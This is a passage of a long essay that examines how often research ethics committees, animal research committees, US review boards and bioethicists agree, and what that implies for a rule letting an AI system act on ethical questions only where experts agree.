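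The reasons varied much more than the verdicts. Fourteen of the 15 committees queried the trial's overall aims and outcomes, and ten commented on side effects or on what would happen if an infection got worse. But 122 of the 130 themes each came from fewer than half the committees, and most of these concerned administrative matters, such as the wording of the information sheet. Some may have reflected the preferences of a single member.

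Trace and Kolstoe defined a "top theme" as one that more than half the committees raised. Each committee's consistency score was the proportion of the themes it raised that were top themes. The average score was 0.23 in exercise 19, 0.35 in exercise 20 and 0.32 in the WHEAT exercise, described below. Only one committee, in the WHEAT exercise, scored above 0.5.

The score is useful as a warning but has problems as a measure of quality. One committee in exercise 19 raised seven of the eight top themes, as many as any other, but scored only 0.19 because it also raised 30 other themes. Another raised four of the eight and scored 0.44 because it raised only five others. A committee also lowers its score if it notices a real danger that everyone else has missed. And since the researchers didn't separate positive comments from negative ones, two committees could count as raising the same theme while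 holding opposite views about it.

Trace and Kolstoe think exercise 19 scored lower because herbal medicine is especially contentious. But part of the difference comes from how they counted. Their top themes for exercise 20 included four that exactly half the committees had raised. Without those four, the average would fall to about 0.26, by a rough calculation, and most of the difference would disappear.

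The exercises also differed from ordinary reviews because the committees knew they would be compared. Trace and Kolstoe suspect that this led some to comment too much and others too little. The committees also couldn't question the researchers, which probably explains why none of the 35 opinions was favourable. For both reasons, the verdicts are a poor guide to what the committees would finally have decided. The themes are probably more reliable, since a committee normally holds most of its discussion before the researchers enter the room.

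This matters for the agreement rule because committees most often respond to an application with a list of demands. If an AI system only approved or refused research, developers could compare its answers with the committees' verdicts. But a system that did the committees' whole job would also tell researchers what to change, and committees agree far less about that than about verdicts. GenEth's test could not have revealed such a gap because it compared only verdicts.

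### A disagreement about consent

In the WHEAT exercise, the committees didn't know anyone was comparing them. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi submitted the same application to 12 committees with the HRA's help. The HRA had asked 88 committees whether they would accept a blind comparison at some point, and 27 agreed. The researchers avoided committees that shared a coordinator, so that nobody would see the application twice. Four coordinators recognised it anyway, and the HRA asked them to keep quiet.

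WHEAT was a real trial in development that would randomly assign about 4,500 premature babies to have milk feeds either stopped or continued during blood transfusions. Premature babies often need transfusions, and some doctors stop feeds during them because they fear that feeding increases the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a serious gut disease. Other doctors think stopping is more dangerous. Both practices are common in the UK.

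The researchers wanted to use opt-out consent. Staff would explain the trial to parents and give them an information sheet, and the baby would take part unless the parents objected. When a committee challenged this, the researchers defended it and refused to drop it. They gave every committee standardised replies so that all judged the same information.

| Response to opt-out consent | Committees | Final decision |
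|---|---|---|
| No concerns | 4 | All approved |
| Wanted a form or better records | 3 | All approved |
| Wanted more justification | 1 | Approved |
| Wanted parents to opt in | 4 | 1 approved, 3 refused |

Nine committees eventually approved the trial, and the other three refused it because of opt-out consent. After the first meeting, 11 committees had asked for written responses and one had refused outright. Agreement therefore fell from 92% at the first decision to 75% at the last. Studies that stop at the first decision, like those of Angell and colleagues and Trace and Kolstoe, can miss this kind of disagreement.

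The three refusals are hard to explain as noise, because the committees made the same objection separately and two of them maintained it after reading the researchers' defence. Nobody submitted the application to the same committees a second time, which would be the only way to rule out noise completely.

Some of the disagreement was about facts. One of the committees that refused thought an opt-out process would suggest to parents that the trial carried no risk. Researchers could check this by asking parents. The committee that changed its mind had first called opt-out consent unethical because of its "subtle push" towards taking part. It accepted the process after the researchers sent more supporting data.

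The remaining disagreement is about values, specifically whether a parent's silence counts as consent. Gale and colleagues argued that doctors don't normally ask parents before continuing or stopping feeds, so the trial would require more permission than ordinary care does. They also argued that requiring parents to opt in would produce a healthier sample and therefore less useful results. One committee replied that researchers should ask for consent because they had the opportunity to do so. Another called opt-out consent "recruitment without consent" and "not a concept that the Committee recognises". A committee could accept all the figures on recruitment and bias and still believe that researchers have a duty to ask parents directly.

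The classification is a little uncertain for the committee that made the last objection, because it refused without any correspondence. The evidence that persuaded another committee might have persuaded it too.

The committees also differed over other parts of the application, in ways that look much more like noise or taste. One committee wanted the two-page information sheet rewritten to make sure it covered everything, while another found it too long and wanted it simplified. Both dropped these requests once the researchers explained themselves. An AI system that counted only first reactions couldn't distinguish this kind of difference from the dispute about consent.

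Ten of the 12 committees objected to a sentence telling parents that babies outside the trial might face more risk than those in it. Gale and colleagues thought this objection was wrong. They believe participants have as much right to hear about possible benefits as about risks, though they accept that the evidence for such a benefit is disputed. They replaced the sentence with a vaguer one, and every committee that finally approved the trial accepted it. Under the agreement rule, a system could have insisted on this change at any threshold up to 83%, whether or not the committees were right.

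Later research has settled some of the facts about opt-out consent, but not the dispute over it. *The WHEAT pilot trial* used an opt-out process. *Challenges of a simplified opt-out consent process in a neonatal randomised controlled trial* found that most of the staff thought this process ethically acceptable but still asked parents to opt in verbally. They did so partly out of habit and partly because the paperwork required them to record consent, much as some of the 12 committees had wanted.

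In *Parent and practitioner experiences of opt-out consent in neonatal intensive care*, Mitchell, Andrzejewska and colleagues (2025) found that parents and staff supported a similar process in a later trial. However, only 21% of the parents had noticed the posters about the trial, and staff had approached some mothers during labour. Mitchell and colleagues still describe an ethical debate about whether opt-out consent respects people's right to decide, and cite the split between the WHEAT committees as evidence of it.

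Agreement in WHEAT was nine out of 12, or exactly 75%, which is the median cut-off in Delphi studies. If the one committee had not changed its mind, agreement would have been 67%, and a system with a 75% threshold would have had to abstain.

### Whether inconsistency is a fault

Some researchers think committees ought to differ. Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019), in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, describe a dilemma for anyone who regularly makes complex moral decisions: an algorithmic process guarantees consistency but leaves out many morally relevant factors, while discretion lets decision-makers consider those factors but leads to inconsistent decisions. They compare research review with criminal sentencing, which has the same problem. Edwards and colleagues also expect some variation from any system of committees, and add that local conditions can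 justify it.

Another defence is that agreement between committees is better evidence when they reach it independently. The HRA uses the results of its exercises to plan guidance and training, and shares them with the committees that took part. This is sensible if a committee has misunderstood the rules. But if the HRA taught every committee the same answer about opt-out consent, their later agreement would show only that the training had worked, and a developer who relied on it would be relying on the HRA's judgement.

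The main reply is that inconsistency treats people unequally. A researcher who submitted WHEAT to one of the 12 committees at random would have had a one in four chance of refusal, for reasons unrelated to the trial's quality. Trace and Kolstoe point out that research participants may be treated unequally too, since one committee may demand a protection that another never mentions. Gale and colleagues think that inconsistency "serves neither patients nor researchers well" and could damage trust.

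Local conditions can't justify the WHEAT result, because the trial was going to run all over the UK whichever committee reviewed it. Differences in value judgement are a stronger defence, since reasonable people do disagree about consent, but this defence is much weaker for some other differences. In exercise 19, committees disagreed about whether the herbal medicine trial would collect "relevant material" under the Human Tissue Act, which is a question of law. Angell and colleagues similarly argue that differences in moral judgement may be acceptable or even desirable, but that differences caused by carelessness or conflicts of interest are not.

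Even where disagreement is reasonable, someone has to decide, and when each application goes to only one committee, the decision in effect depends on which committee happens to receive it. This system also favours researchers who try again. Gale and colleagues advise researchers who believe a refusal is unjustified to resubmit to another committee with a detailed justification. If two of the 12 WHEAT committees, picked at random, had each judged the trial afresh, the chance of both refusing it would have been under 5%.

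Under the agreement rule, a system that abstained on a trial like WHEAT would presumably pass it to a committee, and the answer would depend on which one. Abstaining would keep the system out of the dispute without making the outcome any less arbitrary for the applicant. A system that decided every application itself could treat all applicants alike, but only by taking the same side on opt-out consent every time.

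### Newer data and AI tools

Some years after exercises 19 and 20, the HRA still saw problems with its method. According to the Health Research Authority's *Annual report research ethics committees RECs England* for 2023–24, the exercises were hard to fit into busy meetings, suitable applications were hard to find, and committees waited too long for the results. Between September and December 2023, the HRA tried running the exercise as an online survey. This should make it easier to collect more cases, which the earlier studies most lacked. But if members answer alone, the results will measure agreement between individuals, not between committees that have discussed a case.

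The Health Research Authority's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research*, which covers 2026 to 2028, includes clearer advice on when work on AI counts as research and so needs review. This advice does not address whether AI could carry out the review.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors in Evaluating STROBE Checklists* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on a related task, using a checklist for reporting medical studies. The models agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting items, but less on complex items about methods. Many of the one-off comments in exercise 19 concerned information sheets and consent forms. If the result carries over, software could check the routine parts of these documents before a meeting, which would make the requests more uniform and leave the committee more time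 for the ethical questions.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three AI models with human reviewers on 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. All three models could distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. But the models' reviews more often criticized missing comparisons with standard methods, while the human reviews more often raised how much computation a method needed. These reviews judged scientific merit rather than ethics, but as with the committees, there was more agreement on verdicts than on reasons. A developer who tested an AI ethics reviewer only on its verdicts could easily overestimate how closely its reasoning matches a committee's.

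UK committees already have something like an agreement rule. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document*, a small sub-committee may decide on proposals that "present no material ethical issues", without a full meeting. These would be the obvious applications to give an AI system first. The comparisons by Angell, Gale, and Trace and Kolstoe used full committees and so left these applications out, which means agreement across all research may well be higher than those studies suggest. However, it is hard to tell which applications belong in this group. WHEAT compared two treatments that hospitals already used every day. Four of the 12 committees saw nothing wrong with its consent process, while three thought it bad enough to stop the trial.

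## US review boards and animal research committees

In the UK, a central process can send an application to almost any committee in the country. American universities have traditionally judged their own researchers' plans, using institutional review boards for studies on people and animal research committees, formally called institutional animal care and use committees, for studies on animals. Comparisons between American committees therefore test both whether committees apply the same standards and whether they go easier on their own colleagues.

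### Animal protocols judged twice

In 2001 the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog published a comparison of animal research committees in *Science*. Herzog (2013) describes the study in the lecture *The Animal Research Controversy*. They recruited 50 randomly selected university committees and paid each $400. Each committee provided the last three animal behaviour protocols it had judged, 150 in all. The researchers removed anything identifying the university or the scientists and sent each protocol to a second committee, whose members also rated it individually.

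The second committees reached a different decision on about 118 of the 150 protocols (79%). The first committees had approved at least 72 protocols as written, and the second committees approved only six of those as written. The second committees rejected 17 protocols outright, 16 of which the first committees had approved.

*The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* uses Plous and Herzog's study to argue that animal research is too easy to get approved. It quotes their finding that agreement "did not exceed chance levels". This was true whether or not the research involved painful or terminal procedures.

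Chance agreement can be this low when the first and second committees reach each decision at very different rates. In an invented example, the first committees approve half the protocols as written and ask for changes to the rest. The second committees approve 5% as written, ask for changes to 35%, and postpone or refuse the other 60%. Two committees deciding at random at these rates would agree on 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 20% of protocols. Observed agreement of 21% would then give a kappa of about 0.01.

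Part of the 79% therefore comes from the second committees being stricter about nearly everything. If strictness were the only difference, the second committees would still have been hardest on the protocols that had worried the first. But Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, reports no significant relation between the two sets of verdicts. This is a bigger problem for the agreement rule than strictness, because a developer could adjust for a strict panel but could do little with one whose verdicts are unrelated to another panel's.

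Most of the disagreements were fairly mild, as in the UK. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the committees had approved 98% of their own protocols, which leaves about three unapproved. Outright refusals can therefore explain at most about 20 of the 118 disagreements. In the others, the committees presumably differed over whether to ask for changes or more information.

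### Explanations for the disagreement

The study was controversial, and Plous and Herzog answered their critics in *Science* later that year. Some features of the design probably increased disagreement. A university's own committee could question the scientist and might already know the laboratory, while the second committee had only an anonymous document. The second committee also knew that it could ask for more information without delaying anybody's research.

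The members' individual ratings are harder to explain this way, because members of the same committee had the same document and still agreed poorly about the quality of a study's design, the clarity of the proposal and its scientific value. Reviewers said they understood little or nothing of about 35% of the protocols. Their ratings of those protocols may reflect noise more than a difference in values.

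Members agreed only about how much pain an animal would suffer, and Varga points out that they had detailed criteria for this question and no other. But written criteria don't always produce agreement. Herzog once asked three members of another committee, at his own university, to classify a study in which a scientist caught sparrows and drew their blood. One put it in the federal category for no pain or distress, another in the category for pain that the researchers relieve, and the third in the category for unrelieved pain. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that people can read the same definitions differently.

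Committees that agreed about pain could still disagree about whether it was worth causing. In an earlier study that Varga describes, Rebecca Dresser (1989) gave four invented protocols to 32 American committees. The committees generally agreed that the researchers should do more to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to judge whether the research justified using animals.

A later Swedish study found a clearer conflict of values. Researchers asked 47 committee members about using more animals so that each would suffer less, and about a third rejected the trade, according to *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025). Better evidence about animal pain would not resolve this disagreement, which was about how to weigh one animal's suffering against the use of another. An AI system that needed 75% agreement to act would have to abstain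 on the question.

Favouritism might explain why the first committees were so lenient. Hansen and colleagues, two of whom worked for the animal rights group PETA, examined the committees at 21 leading research institutions. On average, 67% of the members were animal researchers, 15% were vets, 10% had no tie to the institution and 8% were non-scientists from inside it. They argue that this make-up biases committees towards approval.

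But the second committees in Plous and Herzog's study presumably had a similar make-up and were much stricter, so a shared interest in animal research can't explain the difference by itself. Personal ties are a better explanation, since members may not want to criticise friends, and researchers on a committee need their colleagues' goodwill when their own protocols come up. The study can't separate the effect of these ties from that of the first committees' better information. Still, an AI company that used its own staff as the panel would have the same problem with personal ties, and it would find it almost impossible to hide whose product they were judging.

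Animal research committees decide by majority vote, and animal researchers hold enough seats on an average committee that they could approve a protocol without anyone else's support. With a 75% threshold, they would need votes from some other members, but the vets' votes alone would be enough. Raising the threshold does little to bring in outside opinion if most of the panel comes from one profession.

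Herzog had hoped that the results would lead researchers and the government to find ways to make committees work better, but said in 2013 that this had not happened. Milford and colleagues found 12 studies of animal committees' decisions published between late 2012 and mid-2024. None appears to repeat the comparison, so the best evidence on agreement between these committees is more than twenty years old. Seven of the 12 studies relied on what members reported about themselves. Members of American committees said, for instance, that they searched thoroughly for alternatives to animals, but records of committees' work showed only sporadic discussion of alternatives.

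### One study before many human-research boards

Researchers running a study at several American sites used to need approval from a board at each one, so the boards' reviews of the same study could be compared without a planned experiment. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a project to improve quality of care through the boards at 14 sites. Thirteen of the boards reviewed it independently.

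Twelve boards used expedited review, in which one or a few members decide on low-risk research without a full meeting. The other two reviewed the project at a full meeting. The sites also differed over consent, with 11 of the 14 requiring that it be documented.

| Question | Most common answer | Case-level agreement | Chance that two random sites matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which level of review? | Expedited (12 of 14) | 86% | 74% |
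| Must researchers document consent? | Yes (11 of 14) | 79% | 64% |

A system with an agreement threshold of 75% could have insisted on documented consent, but at 80% it would have had to abstain. The percentages come from a single project, so they don't measure how often boards agree in general. Calculating kappa would require several projects.

Choosing the level of review means judging how much attention a study needs, and experts can disagree about which studies to expedite, as these boards did. Limiting an AI system to expedited studies would therefore raise the same difficulty as limiting it to the work of the UK's sub-committees.

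Approval by several boards can also hide how little they considered. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 protocol reviews at ten large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of reviews, but in half they did not compare the research's risks with its benefits. In 21% of reviews of research with more than minimal risk, they did not discuss ways to reduce it. Some members may have thought about these matters without mentioning them, or found nothing in the application to question. But if two boards approve a study without weighing its risks against its benefits, their agreement is poor evidence that the risks are acceptable.

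In the worst case, every board makes the same mistake. Herzog describes a trial that gave premature babies different levels of oxygen. Babies who received more oxygen were more likely to develop eye disease and blindness, while those who received less were more likely to die. Boards at 23 institutions, including Yale and Duke, had approved the trial. In 2013 the federal office that protects research participants found problems with the consent documents. Herzog thinks the form clearly failed to include a warning to parents that taking part could harm their children.

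The trial was very controversial, and not everybody accepted the criticism. But if the federal office was right, the agreement rule would have failed at every threshold. A system trained on the boards' decisions would have learned to approve the consent form. The approvals may also have been less independent than they look, if the boards all started from the same draft form and concentrated on its wording.

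### Giving one board the decision

Repeated review also took a lot of work. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* describes four related projects on treating depression in Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and clinics. Over six years, the researchers dealt with 13 review boards and submitted more than 100 applications, amendments and renewals.

The federal government responded by reducing the number of boards. Under a policy of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, trials at several sites should use a single board. *A Blueprint for the Conduct of Large, Multisite Trials in Telemedicine* says the policy is meant to reduce paperwork and duplication. It also says that it is difficult to choose the board and to persuade the other institutions to give up their own review.

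The Common Rule, the regulations that many federal agencies share for research on people, now has a similar requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cooperative Research* section requires US institutions working together on a study to rely on one board for the American part. The federal agency behind the research names the board, or the lead institution proposes one. Hurley's *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule* explains two exceptions, one for when a law, including tribal law, requires more than one review, and one for when the agency decides that a single board is not appropriate. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Single IRB Exception Determinations* lists two such decisions, one from 2019 and one from 2020 that covers some research during the COVID-19 pandemic.

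The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates trials of drugs and medical devices, proposed a matching rule in the Federal Register (2022). In its analysis of the likely effects, *Institutional Review Boards*, the FDA expected the rule to reduce administrative and coordination costs. But in February 2026 the FDA's regulation, in the *Cooperative research* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, still provided only that institutions "may use joint review" or rely on another board. A company running a drug trial without federal support could therefore still send it to several boards.

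None of these rules makes experts agree. If a US trial divided boards as WHEAT divided UK committees, with nine in favour and three against, a single board would still approve or refuse it, and nobody would learn what the others thought. Because the lead institution can propose the board, it could also propose a sympathetic one. Single-board review also removes evidence that an agreement rule would need, because a developer looking through records with only one verdict per study will never find a disagreement.

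### Permission without agreement

Under the single-board system, the responsible board decides whether a study can go ahead, even if most or all other boards would have decided differently. Whether somebody may act is therefore a separate question from whether experts agree, and institutions have long answered the first by assigning jurisdiction, meaning the authority to decide a particular kind of case.

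The agreement rule makes expert disagreement a reason for an AI system not to act, even though the person who receives the case may act despite the same disagreement. An alternative rule would let the system act on a contested type of case if a body with jurisdiction had ruled on it. For example, a national research authority could decide that opt-out consent is acceptable in trials that compare two standard treatments. Software that screens applications could then follow that ruling, even if a quarter of committees still thought it wrong.

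The Andersons would probably object that this lets a machine act on the questions they wanted to keep it away from. The best answer is that the authority has made the moral decision and the machine carries it out, but this is convincing only when the ruling clearly covers the case. If the machine also has to decide whether a treatment counts as "standard", it may be settling a disputed question that the authority left open.

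Relying on jurisdiction also loses much of the appeal of the agreement rule, which let developers avoid settling what morality requires. An authority would have to settle it for them, and it could be wrong. An AI company able to choose the authority could look for a lenient one, just as it could choose a like-minded panel. The authority would need to be independent of the company, and another body would need the power to correct it, as the federal office did with the 23 boards.

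Human-research rules also separate responsibility from the power to decide. Under the Common Rule's *Cooperative Research* section on eCFR, each institution in a joint project remains responsible for protecting its participants, even when another institution's board has approved the research. A hospital using an AI system under someone else's ruling could have the same duty, along with the power to stop the system if it was harming patients. This matters more for software because a review board's mistake usually affects one study, while software could repeat a mistaken ruling in every case it handles.

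## Clinical ethics consultants and bioethicists

An AI system acting on its own would more often have to decide what to do about one person, sometimes within hours and without all the facts, than approve research as review boards do. This is closer to the work of clinical ethics consultants, who advise hospital staff, patients and families when they are unsure or disagree about a patient's care.

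### How consultants work

A consultation starts when a doctor, patient or relative asks for one. The consultant then reads the medical records, speaks to the people involved and leads a discussion of the options, according to *Emotional Responses in Clinical Ethics Consultation Decision-Making* (Dahò, 2025). Dahò asked 52 consultants in the United States and ten European countries to describe a challenging case. About 44% described a case involving a terminally ill patient, and 30% of the cases involved a request to stop treatment.

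Ethics consultations may arise more often from uncertainty than from open conflict. *Clinical ethics case consultation in a university department of cardiology* covers 24 consultations at a German hospital. In 18 of them, the main reason for the request was uncertainty about how to balance a treatment's likely benefits and harms. Only six arose because staff disagreed with each other or with the patient.

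Under the American Medical Association's *Ethics consultations* (2022), consultants make recommendations that nobody has to accept, although doctors who reject them should explain why. An AI system acting alone under the agreement rule would therefore have more power than the experts it copies. It would also remove a safeguard, because a doctor who knows the patient could no longer reject advice that doesn't fit.

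Some consultants only set out which options are ethically permissible, without recommending one. *Is there a need for a clear advice*, a study of 243 consultations at another German hospital, compares those that ended in a recommendation with those that did not. Two consultants might both think it acceptable either to continue or to stop a treatment, but choose differently if made to pick. A count of their choices would show a disagreement, even though neither would object to the other's choice. A panel for an AI system should therefore say which options it rules out as well as which it prefers.

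In *Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan*, ethics consultants knew only what anonymous clients had told them, and in many cases they withheld judgement because they had too little information. Panels that judge short written cases face the same problem, and their members have to guess if the form has no "cannot tell" option.

### The same patient, many consultants

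In a 1993 *JAMA* study, Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking tested whether consultants agree. They surveyed 154 people at the annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, with a response rate of 77%. The questionnaire described seven invented patients in a persistent vegetative state, in which a person is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. The cases differed in what the patient had written in advance about treatment and in what the family wanted. Respondents said what life-prolonging treatment they would recommend for each patient. Later writers usually cite the study as evidence that consultants can give quite different advice about the same patient.

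The design suits the agreement rule well because the diagnosis is the same in every case, so any difference in agreement should come from the patient's instructions or the family's wishes. Fox and Stocking also asked respondents what treatment they would want for themselves. If consultants recommend what they would personally want, a panel's agreement depends on its members' own preferences.

It is hard to say whether consultants agree more today. *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (Fox, Daskal and Stocking, 2007) followed up the first study, but on the same condition. Guidelines on treating these patients already existed in 1993, so even a clear rise in agreement might reflect better knowledge of the guidelines and would be weak evidence about agreement in harder cases.

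Most newer research describes real consultations, in which each patient gets one consultant or one team, so there is no second opinion to compare, as with single-board review. Dahò asked consultants whether they would make the same decision again. Only 5% said they would change it, though 12% were uncertain about it and 45% reported feelings of inadequacy or remorse. The 5% may be too low, since people can be reluctant to admit mistakes. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show whether other consultants would have made the same decisions.

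In a recent exercise for The Ethics Dispatch's *Ask a Bioethicist* (2026), three bioethicists independently considered the same case, in which a patient had refused a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds but her husband and adult daughter had consented to it. The organisers wanted to show how reasonable people can weigh the same values differently and reach different conclusions. The exercise can't be used to estimate agreement, because it involved only three people and one case, chosen to make that point. The organisers chose a case about refusal of treatment even though this is the subject on which bioethicists agree most when asked general questions.

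### What bioethicists and philosophers agree on

Surveys reach far more experts than vignette studies, but their questions are mostly about types of action, not patients. In *Bioethicists Today*, Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024) report the Views in Bioethics Survey of 824 US bioethicists. They tried to contact everyone who had spoken at the main American bioethics conference in 2021 or 2022 or belonged to a US bioethics training programme, and 48% of the 1,713 people they reached completed the survey. In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compare these results with their own survey of 200 people who write for or edit bioethics journals.

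Philosophers in general answered some similar questions. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, summarises the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, a few of them in applied ethics. The table shows selected questions from all three surveys, with the share of respondents who took the most popular side on each.

| Most popular position | Who answered | Share | Reaches 75%? | Reaches 90%? |
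|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients may refuse beneficial treatment | Bioethics authors and editors | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Abortion is permissible | US bioethicists | 87% | Yes | No |
| Paying for organs is impermissible | US bioethicists | 85% | Yes | No |
| There is a moral duty to be vaccinated | Bioethics authors and editors | 83.5% | Yes | No |
| Choosing embryos to avoid somewhat painful conditions is permissible | US bioethicists | 82% | Yes | No |
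| First-trimester abortion is permissible | Philosophers | 82% | Yes | No |
| Choosing embryos for traits such as eye colour is impermissible | US bioethicists | 78% | Yes | No |
| Capital punishment is impermissible | Philosophers | 75% | Just | No |
| Voluntary active euthanasia is permissible | Bioethics authors and editors | 73.5% | No | No |
| Trading off human against animal welfare is permissible | US bioethicists | 70% | No | No |
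| Human genetic engineering is permissible | Philosophers | 64% | No | No |
| Clinicians may help patients end their lives on request | US bioethicists | 59% | No | No |
| Eating meat is permissible | Philosophers | 48% | No | No |
| Children with gender dysphoria should be allowed puberty blockers | Bioethics authors and editors | 35% | No | No |

Eight of the 14 positions in the table reach 75% agreement, the usual cut-off in Delphi studies. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since only one position reaches 90%. These proportions are not estimates of coverage, because surveys concentrate on controversial questions and rarely include ones with obvious answers, such as whether doctors may steal from patients.

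The same survey covered research ethics. *Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical Research* reports that bioethicists broadly opposed publishing instructions for making viruses that could cause a pandemic. They were divided over whether trials in low-income countries may use the local standard of care, and over restrictions on pregnant adults taking part in research.

Pierson and colleagues found the most consensus on a question close to the one at the top of the table. Bioethicists thought it wrong for a clinician to give life-saving care to an adult who has refused it and has the capacity to decide. The GenEth panel, by contrast, disagreed more about refusal of treatment than about anything else. The results probably differ because the survey question stipulates that the patient has capacity, while some of the dilemmas in GenEth's line of research depend on whether a refusal is fully autonomous.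 Even though experts agree on what to do when a patient has capacity, a hospital's AI system would still have to judge whether a frightened patient with a fever has it.

Other high scores also hide disagreement. A reader's breakdown of the survey's charts, posted under *Survey: bioethicists' views on bioethical issues*, splits the 87% on abortion into 41% who thought it always or almost always permissible and 46% who chose a weaker answer. The second group might well want to know more before agreeing that an AI system should act on a particular request. 70% of bioethicists accept trade-offs between human and animal welfare, but that doesn't settle the rate of exchange. When the survey asked how many chimpanzee deaths would be acceptable to prevent one expected human death, with answers capped at 1,000, the median was 14.

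The answer options on a survey can also change the result. About 63% of respondents said that preventing a death is equally important whatever the person's age. Yet 80% thought it permissible to consider how long patients would live after an expensive treatment when deciding who should be eligible for it. In a comment on the survey team's summary, Pierson suggests that respondents who found it hard to choose between patients of different ages picked "equally important" when they meant "unsure". If so, a system that took the first answer at face value would be acting on a consensus that doesn't exist.

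Someone also has to decide how to count experts who take no side. About 64% of philosophers called human genetic engineering permissible, 19% called it impermissible, and the rest gave some other answer. Agreement falls short of a 75% threshold if everyone is counted, but reaches 77% if only those who took a side are counted. Counting everyone is better for a machine that acts alone, since an expert who can't decide has not endorsed the action.

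### Who counts as a moral expert

All these percentages describe people whom a survey team classified as experts, since bioethics has no equivalent of a medical licence. In the podcast episode *Emily Largent and Govind Persad*, Pierson and Gibert report that 63% of their respondents had a PhD, 25% a medical or nursing degree and 12% a law degree. Largent, a bioethicist who worked on the survey, thinks the lack of a common credential is a fairly big problem. Persad, another of its authors, points out that people can have insight into questions of value without any documented expertise.

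Peter Singer gave the classic argument for moral expertise in *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that someone who understands moral concepts, can spot a bad argument and has plenty of time to collect the facts should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. The argument doesn't require any special moral sense, only that practice and preparation help in ethics as they do in most subjects.

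One objection is that people in a free society hold many reasonable values, so nobody can be an expert on what others ought to do. In *Moral expertise in the clinic*, McClimans and Slowther (2016) reply that doctors and scientists also rely on values, and we still regard them as experts. A doctor who recommends surgery, for example, has judged how much risk is worth taking. They think moral experts can rely on values too, if they make those values explicit. This reply works well for a consultant, who can explain those values to a family, but less well for an AI system that receives only the panel's verdicts.

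*Being sensible about ethics expertise* (2016) argues that ethicists cannot answer enough moral questions for their knowledge of what people should do to count as expertise. But it also rejects the idea that they should only mediate, because society gave them the job of preventing wrongs in medicine.

Even if moral experts exist, we may be unable to identify them. In another episode (*Sarah McGrath*), Pierson and Gibert ask what we would need to know about someone to treat them as a moral expert. McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, has argued in her own work that ethics lacks the independent checks other fields have. We can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we can compare an ethicist's verdicts only with moral opinions, whether our own or other people's. A developer who uses "easy" cases to test candidates for a panel is therefore selecting people who share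 the developer's view of which answers are obvious.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found more direct evidence against philosophers' expertise. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of similar moral dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first case, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the second, someone can stop it only by pushing a person into its path. People who read the pushing case first tended to judge the two cases more alike.

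The order of the cases has no bearing on what is right, so an expert should be able to ignore it. But it influenced the philosophers about as much as everyone else, and even affected which general principles they later endorsed. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. The effect was no smaller for these participants, or for philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand.

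These experiments are better evidence than Hooker and Kim had for their claim that professionals' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. They don't refute Singer, since answering a familiar puzzle on a web form is very different from spending a day with a patient's records and family. But most proposals for an expert panel involve something closer to answering puzzles on a web form.

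The order effect may also inflate measured agreement. If all panel members read the cases in the same order, it pushes their judgments in the same direction, whereas ordinary noise pushes them in different directions and lowers the agreement score. A developer could easily fix this by giving each member the cases in a different random order, which might remove some of the apparent consensus.

The agreement rule could work without moral experts in Singer's sense. It requires people who can tell which questions are contested, and a bioethicist who has read the arguments on both sides of a dispute should be good at that even if her own answer is no better than a layperson's. But applying the rule means counting panel members' own answers, not asking them whether a question is contested. Counting answers is a reliable way to find disputes only if the panel members differ in the ways that lead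 people to disagree about these questions.

### A like-minded panel

American bioethicists differ from one another less than Americans in general do. Cranston (2024), quoting the survey paper in *At the Table or On the Menu*, reports that 87% of the bioethicists surveyed were liberal, compared with 25% of Americans. They were also less religious. Pierson and Gibert add that 81% were white and nearly two-thirds had a parent with an advanced degree.

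The surveyed bioethicists may not be typical of the people who give ethical advice in hospitals. Lo (2024), in *Does It Matter That Surveyed Bioethicists Are Not Similar to Patients*, notes that about 1,750 people were eligible for the survey, while US hospitals have about 27,000 clinical ethics consultants. The survey would have missed many who work for religious hospitals, and Lo thinks it may therefore underestimate strong opposition to abortion and assisted dying. The survey team defends its definition on practical grounds, since anyone can call themselves a bioethicist and a looser definition would have meant worse contact details and fewer replies.

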